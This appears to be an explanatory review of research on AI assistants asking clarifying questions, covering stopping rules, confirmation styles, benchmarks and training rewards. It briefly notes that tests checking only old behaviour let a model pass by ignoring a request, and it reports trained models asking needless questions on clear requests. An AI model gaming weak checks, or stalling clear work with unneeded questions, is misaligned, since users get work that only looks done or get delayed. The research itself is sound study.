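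The tests that trigger a retry also determine the score, which gives the method an advantage it might not have elsewhere. They check only the original behaviour, so a model that ignored the new request and returned the old code would often pass. The results therefore don't show how well the models made the changes.

Most users don't have tests for a sales summary, but the assistant can compare the new version with the old one. If the user asked only for slides, last quarter's total should not change.

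### Starting again from one request

A user can also start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the assistant to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the result to a new chat. This removes the earlier wrong answers, which would remain if the user restated the requirements in the same conversation.

The evidence for this advice is indirect. In the experiment, the models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction, but the researchers had checked that message by hand against the original. An assistant's own summary might omit a requirement, or include "one page" as though the user had asked for it, so the user should read the summary before using it.

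Starting again also discards useful work. In the sales example, the new conversation would need the draft with its checked figures as well as the list of requirements. When Li and colleagues removed every earlier reply, results on code got worse, which suggests how much this can matter.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

A more selective remedy is to find and remove only the faulty reply. Li and colleagues tested this on 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the complete instruction. They replaced one assistant reply at a time with "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's later messages and let the model respond again.

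Replacing at least one reply improved the result in 64% of these conversations. But on average, replacing a reply helped for only 32% of the replies in a conversation, made no difference for 58%, and made the result worse for 11%. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help. The researchers could identify the harmful replies only because they could score the final answer, which an assistant usually can't do.

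*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a way to find the mistake without knowing the right answer. In its example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Every flight it then suggests will be wrong, but the user's rejecting one doesn't reveal which detail the assistant misread.

Their method, Loci, estimates the probability that each recorded detail is wrong:

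cᵢ = Σ b(x), added up over every result x that detail i rules out

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, given the recorded details and the user's rejection of the assistant's proposal. If a detail rules out many of the likely results, it is probably the mistake.

Suppose the assistant has recorded "last quarter" and "slides", and the user rejects the result without explaining why. The user stated the period plainly, so the assistant gives that detail a 95% chance of being right. It inferred the form from a remark about a screen and gives that 70%. If all four versions were equally likely at the start, the three that remain have these weights:

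| Version | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter, one page | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 85% |
| Full year, slides | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 10% |
| Full year, one page | 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 | 4% |

The form is wrong in the first and third versions, so there is about a 90% chance that the assistant misread it. The chance that it misread the period is about 15%. The two add up to more than 100% because the assistant could have misread both.

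Loci then removes the most doubtful detail from the record if the probability of a mistake is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and leaves the record alone and continues with the task if the probability is low. The best cut-off points depend on how hard it would be to recover a correct detail that had been removed.

Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games in which Llama-3.1-8B asked its own questions and sometimes misread the replies. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for the best of the simpler methods for choosing which detail to check and 41.8 for starting again. Asking Llama to find its own mistakes also worked less well than Loci.

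The advantage was smaller on requests such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Loci needed 2.6 interactions and starting again needed 3.2, fewer than any of the simpler methods. Removing every doubtful detail without checking did even better than Loci's usual mixture of removing and confirming. The assistant in this test could ask directly for the price or the area, so it lost little by discarding a correct detail.

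Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, which is possible for flights but hard for most writing tasks. It suits users who reject a result without explaining what is wrong, as people often did in Ask2Decide. But it assumes that the user's goal stays the same. The user might ask for last quarter, see the draft and then decide that the board needs the full year, even though the assistant read the original request correctly. Asking about the period would reveal the change, but Loci might check several less certain details first.

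## Deciding when to stop asking and confirm

After each reply, the assistant has to decide whether to ask another question, and the reply may have changed how useful that question is. In the sales example, once the user said "last quarter", the form was easy enough to guess that it was no longer worth asking about. A reply can also make the next question more useful. If all four versions are equally likely, asking about the form saves 2.5 minutes before the user names the period and 5 minutes afterwards.

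The user may also leave before the assistant has finished asking. Suppose each question has a 5% chance of making the user give up and spend 20 minutes writing the summary by hand. The expected time the user loses per question then rises from 3 minutes to about 4, which is as much as asking about the period would save. An assistant can reduce this loss by asking its most valuable question first and by delivering a draft with stated assumptions if the user doesn't reply.

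### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. Dong and colleagues found that results improved with more questions up to a point and then got worse, because the extra answers were no longer worth the burden of asking. The best number depended on the task and on how burdensome each question was.

A cap is more flexible, since the assistant can stop before reaching it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps of one to three questions on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, in customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Without a cap, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions. Capping questions lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100, but it cut the burden on the user's attention by more than half, from 29.5 to 13.7. The burden measure counts every question and adds a penalty for those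 that a language model judges hard to read or unnecessary. Caps worked less well in a research task where the user held 2 to 20 clues. There, caps of one to eight questions reduced the burden only from 19.0 to 16.0, and the task score fell from 32.7 to 29.6.

A confidence threshold adapts to the conversation, because the assistant keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure. But it doesn't account for the stakes or for how much another step would help, which *Stop or Clarify?* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, points out can differ between two equally uncertain situations. For example, an assistant may be 60% sure which period the user wants and 60% sure that the auditors won't revise the figures. The user can settle the period in one reply but can't settle what the auditors will do, so asking about the auditors would waste time.

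The third rule is to stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with the others on their animal and medical games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tried nine settings of the simpler rules at each cost, and the table shows the best one.

| Cost of a question (lowest = 1) | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | **8.64** |
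| 2 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | **7.72** |
| 5 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | **5.01** |
| 10 | Stop at 50% confidence | **2.28** | 1.38 |
| 20 | Ask nothing | **0** | −0.96 |

No simpler rule was best in every case, so a developer would have to find the right one by trial and error. The value rule needed no tuning, but it fails when the model's estimates are wrong, as Gemini's probably were at the two highest costs. It can also stop too soon if it looks only one question ahead, as it would when choosing among four equally likely sales summaries.

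Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value rule, and it did poorly. Its attention cost was 30.7, slightly higher than with no limit, and the judge rated its questions as less valuable. But this version estimated information gain rather than improvement in the result, so it could have approved questions like the one about fonts.

### When the user can correct the result

All three rules can also go wrong when they leave out what happens after the assistant acts. The user can't take back an email sent to the directors but can correct a draft, and the correction may give the assistant the same information as an answer to a clarifying question.

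Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this difference into a method called REVOIR:

1. The model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how good the next result would be.
3. It simulates the user's response to a draft, which may be a correction, and estimates the combined value of the draft and the corrected version.
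4. It subtracts the costs of reading, answering and correcting, and asks only if asking comes out ahead.

In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often went ahead without asking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging whether a question would help, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

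### A test with a known stopping point

In most conversations, nobody can say exactly when the assistant has learned enough. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Google DeepMind, introduces MT-InfoSeek, a test suite of 5,251 problems for which that point is known. The problems cover logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

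Each structured problem consists of variables, rules connecting them, some known values and a target variable. The model has enough information when every combination of values that fits the rules and the known values gives the target the same value. The number of unknowns, k, is the size of the smallest set of variables that would determine the target whatever their values.

For example, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these facts are certain to identify the animal, so k is 3. But the stopping point also depends on the answers. If the model first learns that the animal has gills, it is a shark and the model should stop after that question. The model needs all three answers to identify a turtle.

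The main measure is final sufficiency, meaning whether the collected facts are enough to identify the target, regardless of what the model then answers. Accuracy alone can mislead because a model can guess correctly. In an existing medical test, one model got 58% to 69% of the answers right from the incomplete opening information. MT-InfoSeek makes guessing less useful by pairing the same opening information with different hidden answers.

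### What the models asked

The models classed only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems as complete, but they underestimated how much information was missing. GPT-5 gave the correct number of unknowns for 94% of problems with one unknown, 50% with two and 26% with three.

The models also had trouble choosing the right facts. When they had to list the missing facts in advance, none got the list exactly right for more than 40% of problems with two unknowns or 20% of those with three. Telling them the number of unknowns helped only modestly.

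A poor first question usually did little harm. When their second question was the first to uncover a needed fact, 12 of 14 models ended the conversation with enough information almost as often as when their first question uncovered one. In the logic and biology problems, models often learned more by asking the same number of questions over several turns than all at once, presumably because each answer helped them choose the next question.

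### When they stopped

The table shows how often three models stopped at the right point on problems with three unknowns. The percentages are calculated from the study's figures for final sufficiency and for questions asked after that point.

| Model | Problems | Ended without enough | Stopped on time | Asked too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Logic | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | Gene networks | 19.8% | 72.3% | 7.9% |
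| GPT-5-mini | Logic | 14.2% | 6.8% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gene networks | 42.5% | 37.1% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mathematics | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Logic | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gene networks | 76.2% | 21.3% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Mathematics | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0% |

On the logic problems, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash both rarely stopped at the right time, at about the same rate, but GPT-5 usually asked too many questions and Gemini-3-Flash too few. GPT-5 does better on the final sufficiency metric because it doesn't penalize extra questions. GPT-5-mini stopped perfectly in mathematics but badly in logic, so a model that stops well on one kind of task may not do so on another.

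Huang and colleagues also tried blocking early answers. If a model tried to answer a logic problem with three unknowns before it had asked three questions, the system told it to ask again. This raised the share of conversations that ended with enough information from 28% to 53% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but made no significant difference for GPT-5-mini. An assistant can't use this method with a real request, because nobody knows the number of unknowns in advance. Some models also learn during training to stop asking too early.

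### How they used the answers

On logic problems, most of the models tested were right at least 95% of the time when they had all the missing facts, so their failures came mainly from the questions they asked. Lucky guesses hid some of these failures. Gemini-3-Flash correctly answered 67.5% of the problems with three unknowns, although it had enough information to solve only 40.5%. Each problem has two possible answers, so guessing on the rest would bring overall accuracy to about 70%.

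Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed set of questions and answers from a game of 20 questions. The stronger models used the answers better, identifying the hidden object more often. Early questions ruled out most of the possibilities, but later ones often failed to separate similar objects.

In medicine, models that asked questions in the wrong order made more mistakes, even when they collected every necessary fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next.

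These problems are simpler than real requests in some ways. Every question counts equally against the model, and every gap can be filled. The missing details are also facts about a clearly stated problem, so the study doesn't test whether a model can work out what a user wants.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

After an assistant stops asking clarifying questions, it can still check its understanding before it acts. Spoken dialogue systems have done this in two ways. In explicit confirmation, the system asks "You want Friday, correct?" and waits for an answer. In implicit confirmation, it asks "For Friday, which time?" and treats Friday as settled unless the caller objects.

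Danieli and Gerbino, in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, compared two telephone systems for Italian train times in 1993. One confirmed details explicitly, and the other mostly did so implicitly.

| Callers | Confirmation | Calls that succeeded | Turns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members of the public | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| 20 members of the public | Implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
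| 15 laboratory staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| 15 laboratory staff | Implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

Explicit confirmation took longer but more calls succeeded. The speech recogniser's word accuracy was only 52% and 60% in the two trials, so there were many errors to catch. The systems also differed in that only the explicit one gave information about services on the trains, which made its calls longer, and the implicit one referred callers to a human operator after three requests to repeat something.

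Implicit confirmation makes an error harder to correct because the caller has to reject one detail while answering a question about another. In one call, the system misheard Milano and asked, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" This caller corrected the city and gave a time, but many don't recover so easily. *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* (Shin, Narayanan and colleagues, 2002) found that people who discovered an error through implicit confirmation were less likely to get back on track, and took longer to do so, than people who discovered it in other ways, such as being asked to repeat something.

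One compromise is to confirm everything once at the end. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred this when the system had made no errors, but preferred explicit confirmation when it had. Whether there is an error isn't clear before confirmation, so the choice of style has to take into account how likely one is. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice systems, recommends implicit confirmation when the system's confidence is high, and also advises considering the consequences of an error.

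A stated assumption in a chat works much like implicit confirmation. The user can correct it more easily than a misheard city because they can reread it and take time to reply, but they can still overlook it.

### Approving a plan before a long job

Some AI products ask for confirmation by showing an editable plan. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini first drafts a research plan, which the user can change by clicking "Edit plan". The research begins when the user clicks "Start research" and usually takes 5 to 10 minutes. Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* tells users not to overthink their first prompt, since they can change the plan before the research begins.

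Developers who build on Google's research agent can turn on a similar feature. *Gemini Deep Research Agent* gives an example in which a user asks for research on Google's TPU chips, sees the plan, and asks for more on competing hardware and less on history. The agent revises the plan and starts work only after the user approves it. A plan for a long coding job could list the files the assistant will change, the behaviour it will preserve and the tests the result must pass.

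Showing the user a plan is worthwhile if, on average, it saves more time than the plan takes to read. Suppose the plan takes 1 minute to read, the user spots half of the mistakes in it, and a wrong report wastes 15 minutes. Showing the plan then saves time if the chance of a mistake is above about 13%. If the user approves plans out of habit and spots only one mistake in ten, the chance has to be above 67%.

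### What a summary has to show

A summary of requirements can reveal an error only if it would read differently under the wrong interpretation. "I'll summarise our sales figures for the board, all right?" fits all four versions of the sales summary, so a "yes" tells the assistant nothing new. A more useful summary might look like this:

| | What the assistant will do | Where this came from | A mistake the user might spot |
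|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover 1 July to 30 September | User said "last quarter" | The company's financial quarter ended in August |
| 2 | Make slides | User asked for them | The board now wants a printed page |
| 3 | Use actual sales | Assumed | The board wants forecasts |
| 4 | Leave out the newly bought company | Assumed | The board expects to see it |
| 5 | Take last year's figures from the annual accounts | Found in the files | The finance team has since corrected them |
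| 6 | Save a draft without sending it | Assumed | The directors need it tonight |

The table gives exact dates because repeating "last quarter" would hide any disagreement about what it means. It also includes an exclusion and what will happen to the finished document, both of which users may forget to mention.

The sources show the user which lines need the most attention. They also help the assistant avoid mistaking what it found for what the user wants. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues designed their agent to keep the user's statements separate from its own findings. In their example, finding a larger size in stock doesn't show that a customer wants to exchange an item for it.

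If the assistant numbers the items it asks the user to confirm, the user can say "4 is wrong" instead of just "no". *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs* (Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff) quotes a system that asked a caller to confirm a departure city, a destination and a date together. The caller said "no", and the system had to ask again to find out that the destination was wrong.

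A short summary is easier to check, so it should leave out details that wouldn't change the result, such as the font. Assumptions the assistant doesn't know it has made are the hardest to include. Huang and colleagues warn that a model can silently fill in a value it never asked about, and that this may show only in the final answer. The safeguard by She and colleagues checks where each value came from, which can catch some of these assumptions before the assistant writes the summary. If the assistant still misses one, such as the currency, the user's next chance to notice it is in the draft.

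## Training assistants to ask better questions

A developer can improve a model's questions with a prompt, a stopping rule or a calculation of what each question is worth. Training changes the model itself so that it asks good questions without these additions. Choosing what to reward is difficult because a question is useful only once the user has answered it.

### Why rating single replies discourages questions

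Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several replies to the same message, and training makes the kind of reply they prefer more likely. These raters see the conversation so far and the replies, but not how the conversation would continue after each one.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer complete answers that presume too much, though they didn't test this on human raters. For example, a finished page of full-year sales figures looks more helpful than the question "Last quarter or the full year?", because to prefer the question, a rater would have to imagine the user's answer and the better summary that might follow. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite earlier research that linked training on raters'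 preferences to fewer follow-up questions.

Automatic raters can have the same bias. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, unasked, while the other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that scored helpfulness rated the code higher. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. But when Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns and scored the outcome, the question did much better.

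Scoring the later conversation applies the value-of-information rule to training. In the sales example, asking about the period doubles the chance of producing the right version. If the reward is based on the final document, asking therefore earns a higher reward on average, unless the extra turn carries a large deduction.

### Three earlier methods

In STaR-GATE, a language model plays a user with a detailed invented life story. The model in training asks this user questions and then helps with a task such as preparing for a job interview. GPT-4, which can see the life story, writes an ideal response. The method runs ten conversations for each pairing of task and user, and keeps the one that makes the ideal response most probable. The model trains on the kept conversations, and the cycle repeats. After two cycles, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72%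 of tasks.

When trained on questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training it on GPT-4's ideal responses made it invent facts about the user, because those responses used details that hadn't come up in the conversation. The successful version was trained on its own questions and answers, and much of its advantage seems to have come from making better use of the user's replies. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write responses from the trained model's conversations, those responses won at most 57% of comparisons.

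Zhang and colleagues used factual questions, many of which had several correct answers depending on how people read them. For each answer, they simulated a user who expected it. These users replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered the original question. They scored each clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they expected. They scored direct answers the same way and chose the direct answer in a tie, which discouraged needless questions.

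They compared this method with a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Every model always asked one question, so the test measured how good the question was. Across three base models, final answers scored 33 to 37 out of 100 with the new method and 28 to 31 with the reward model. Using the reward model improved one base model by about two points and hardly changed the other two.

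Deciding when to ask was harder. When a version could either ask or answer, its choice matched human labels of whether the question was ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, barely better than the 52.1% expected by chance.

CollabLLM looks further ahead by simulating several turns. Its reward combines task success with a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Wu and colleagues tested it with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained version. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained version than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time.

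The prompted model was the slowest of the three, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its unnecessary questions. The trained version had a milder form of the same problem, and one participant complained of having to repeat information. Participants had to take at least eight turns, which suits an assistant built for conversation, so the study doesn't show how the assistants would compare for someone who wants a quick draft.

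### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

A score for the final answer depends on the model's knowledge and writing as well as its questions. Pranav M R and colleagues measured the questions more directly, by hiding known details and counting how many the assistant recovered. Their assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, writes descriptions for an image generator. Training works as follows:

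1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 separate facts and writes a yes/no check for each.
2. The system hides between 1 and 15 of the facts, choosing important ones more often, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant asks questions, up to one for each hidden fact. It doesn't know how many facts are missing. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
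4. The assistant writes a complete description of the image.
5. A judge model applies the checks to that description. The reward is the share of hidden facts that it contains.
6. The assistant makes 32 attempts at the same request, and the system subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

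One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a nearby light pole. It leaves out eight facts, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy and that the sky is blue. Suppose three attempts recover two, four and six of these facts. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and subtracting the average of 0.5 turns these into −0.25, 0 and +0.25.

Comparing attempts at the same request keeps the assistant from being credited with good questioning when the request was just easy. If nearly every attempt guesses that the sky is blue, the guess also raises the group's average, so it earns almost no credit. An attempt that asks what the sign shows, when most others don't, scores above that average.

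The reward gives every hidden fact equal weight. Weighting the facts by importance gave almost the same results, but the weights came from a language model that was given only the description of the photograph, not what the user wanted the image for.

### Better questions, but too few of them

The researchers trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient one, who could stop at any point. The table shows the share of hidden facts each assistant recovered on 78 new requests from a patient user.

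| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Asking questions raised the untrained assistant's score by only 13 points, compared with about 65 for the version trained with a patient user. Without questions, that version did no better than the untrained assistant, and the other trained version did only about 3 points better. The trained assistants had therefore learned to get information from the user, not to make better guesses.

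Training an assistant with an impatient user gave it no clear advantage with impatient users. When tested with them, the version trained with a patient user recovered 69.1% of the hidden facts, and the version trained with an impatient user recovered 65.9%.

Both versions stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden facts. With a patient user, the version trained with that kind of user asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than there were facts, and the other version asked 4.8 fewer. Across the tests with both kinds of user, recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. A likely reason is that the assistants had never practised deciding when to stop, since the questions in training ended when the assistant reached its limit or the simulated user lost patience.

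### A test with 76 people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, with the plan recorded in advance. In each of six rounds, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. The system generated the image only after the questions ended. Each person did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on a patient user, in random order. The table gives averages per round.

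| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the target image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the final image was to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first prompt. A model scored the similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large as the other's, but both gains were small, and no one asked people whether they could see the difference or liked the result more.

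The trained assistant asked questions less often, but its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. It asked things like "What should be included in the foreground?", where the untrained one might ask "What color are the lanterns?"

The time saving came from answering fewer questions. Each extra answer took about 46 seconds, so two fewer answers account for nearly all of the 94 seconds saved. For the same number of answers, the two assistants took about the same time.

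It is less clear why people stopped sooner with the trained assistant. The researchers suggest that people felt they had communicated enough. They may also have tired of long questions. Satisfaction with the image can't explain it, because nobody saw the image until they had stopped.

Both assistants asked a question at every turn, so the study compares better questions with worse ones. It doesn't show whether either assistant would have done better than one that drew a picture immediately and let the user correct it. The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they could answer almost any question by looking at it. Someone with only a vague picture in mind would find "What should be included in the foreground" much harder to answer.

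### Credit for each question

If an assistant asks three questions and then gives the right answer, a reward for the result doesn't show which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with a method called CIGAsk. It gives each question its own credit:

credit = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

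P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply "last quarter" raised this probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the credit would be log 2, or about 0.69 using natural logarithms. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns no credit, and one that lowers it earns negative credit.

In one test case, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce later tax), and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted asked for "more context", received the same request again and gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and then gave the correct figure for 2019.

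This credit can't teach a model to ask questions if the model never asks any. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus of 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 when the model asks about a clear request or answers an ambiguous one without asking. A separate reward is based on how many words the final answer shares with the correct one.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial reports. The table shows the results of removing parts of the reward. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1.

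| Version | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without credit for each question | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The bonus had by far the larger effect on how often the model asked questions. The credit for each question mainly made the questions more useful. Answers that followed a question scored 0.768 with the credit and 0.700 without it.

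Freezing the copy that calculates the credit also seems to help. When the model in training calculated the credit itself, the answer score was 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. But each of these results comes from a single training run, and the runs may vary a lot. For example, with a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the answer score was 0.702, which is lower than with no bonus.

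The model trained with the full method still asked many unnecessary questions. It asked for clarification on 26% of the clear requests, and only about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, about three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The result depends heavily on the starting model. The same training on Google's Gemma-2-9B produced a model that asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

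### Rewards from a checklist

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward questions according to a checklist. To build their benchmark, AskBench, they have a language model remove important details from ordinary test questions and list what it removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The checklist includes the man's age, his medical history, how suddenly the pain began and the details of the ECG.

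During training, a judge model compares each of the assistant's messages with the checklist and gives these rewards:

| Turn | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about part of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
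| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Keeps asking | −2 |

On 400 questions with missing details, this training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 33% to 62%. The share of cases where it obtained every item on the list before answering rose from 21% to 68%.

Better clarifying questions account for only part of the improvement in accuracy. The trained model also did much better on test questions that had no missing details, with its score on one medical test rising from 65% to 94%. Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison because accuracy on complete problems hardly changed, rising from 76% to 78%. On mathematics problems with missing details, accuracy rose from 42% to 73%, so the clarifying questions probably helped a great deal.

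The checklists also contain details that the model may not need. Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the incomplete questions correctly, though it obtained every detail on the list in only 12% of cases. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses at multiple-choice questions, but when Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of the lists, they also found removed details that weren't strictly decisive. Rewarding the model for covering the list encourages it to ask about such details even when they wouldn't change the answer.

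Every training request had something missing, and the reward penalised any answer before the last turn. The model seems to have learned to ask questions almost regardless of the request. On a separate set of tasks, it asked questions about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. All the published percentages for clear tasks are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that there were only eight of them. CollabLLM showed the same tendency on a larger test, answering 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model.

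### What simulated users can teach wrongly

All of these methods rely on simulated users, because training takes far more conversations than people could provide. But simulated users can make mistakes. In CIGAsk, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models and checked their replies in eight cases. The 7-billion-parameter model answered in line with the user's intent in all eight, and the 3-billion-parameter model in only one. When asked which period the user meant, the 3-billion-parameter model replied "Fiscal Year 2019", but the correct reply was the first to the second quarter.

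An assistant trained with the 3-billion-parameter model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell to 0.677. It had probably learned that good questions often don't help. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were close to those with GPT-4o.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user knew the expected answer, and asking it a clarifying question improved results even when the original question had only one answer. Llama 2's score on these single-answer questions rose from 25 to 38. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still have given hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't.

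The simulated user in the image study had instructions to give one detail at a time. In an audit, 31% of its answers to the assistant trained with a patient user still revealed at least two hidden facts. Nearly all of these facts were on the topic of the question, so the researchers conclude that the assistant wasn't simply exploiting the simulation. But the assistant had named the specific property it wanted for only 18% of the facts it received. It had learned to ask about general topics, which works well with someone who has a complete description to read from, but real people often leave out the fact that matters, as they did in Ask2Decide.

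Training can also make questions harder to answer if the reward doesn't account for the user's effort. The image study limited the number of questions but not their length, which encouraged the assistant to ask for more in each one. In simulation, its questions grew by 22 to 37 words. CollabLLM's length penalty discourages this, though someone still has to choose its size.

The assistant may also adapt to the habits of one simulated user. When Andukuri and colleagues had two other language models play the user, their trained model's best win rate fell from 72% to 65% with one and 62% with the other. They suggest training with several simulated users to make the assistant more robust.

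The judge can also introduce errors. When Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same 50 conversations, each pair agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. They agreed on only 60% to 80% of judgments about earlier turns, and those judgments determine the rewards for individual questions.

The study with 76 people is the best evidence that training can work despite these problems, because an assistant that practised only with a simulated user also asked real people better questions. It also revealed a flaw in the simulation. The impatient simulated user stopped after a random number of questions, however good or tedious they were, so the assistant couldn't learn which questions make people leave. Pranav M R and colleagues propose a simulated user that keeps answering while important details are missing and loses interest once the assistant has most of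 them.

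## Whether clarification reduces misunderstanding

A clarifying question can work in one respect and fail in another. Suppose the assistant asks which period the sales summary should cover and the user answers "last quarter". Researchers could then check four different things:

- whether the assistant obtained the missing fact, which here it did;
- whether it did the task correctly, so that the summary covers last quarter and everything else in it is right too;
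- whether the user feels understood;
- whether the user notices any errors that remain, such as forecasts where the board expects actual sales.

Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. An assistant may learn the period and still add up the wrong figures, and a user who feels understood may not check them. Most tests of models use simulated users and measure whether the task was done correctly, while studies with real users often rely on ratings. Some newer tests score the outcomes separately. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, coding agents build software for a simulated client whose initial requirements are incomplete, and they get one score for their questions and another for the finished software.

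### Early evidence from coding tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o first rewrote each issue as a vague summary. The models then worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the summary alone, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full issue. In the third condition, the prompt required them to ask questions, because otherwise they almost never did.

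All six models fixed significantly more issues when they asked clarifying questions than when they worked from the summary alone, but still significantly fewer than when they had the full issue. The largest relative improvement over the summary alone was 74%. With clarifying questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

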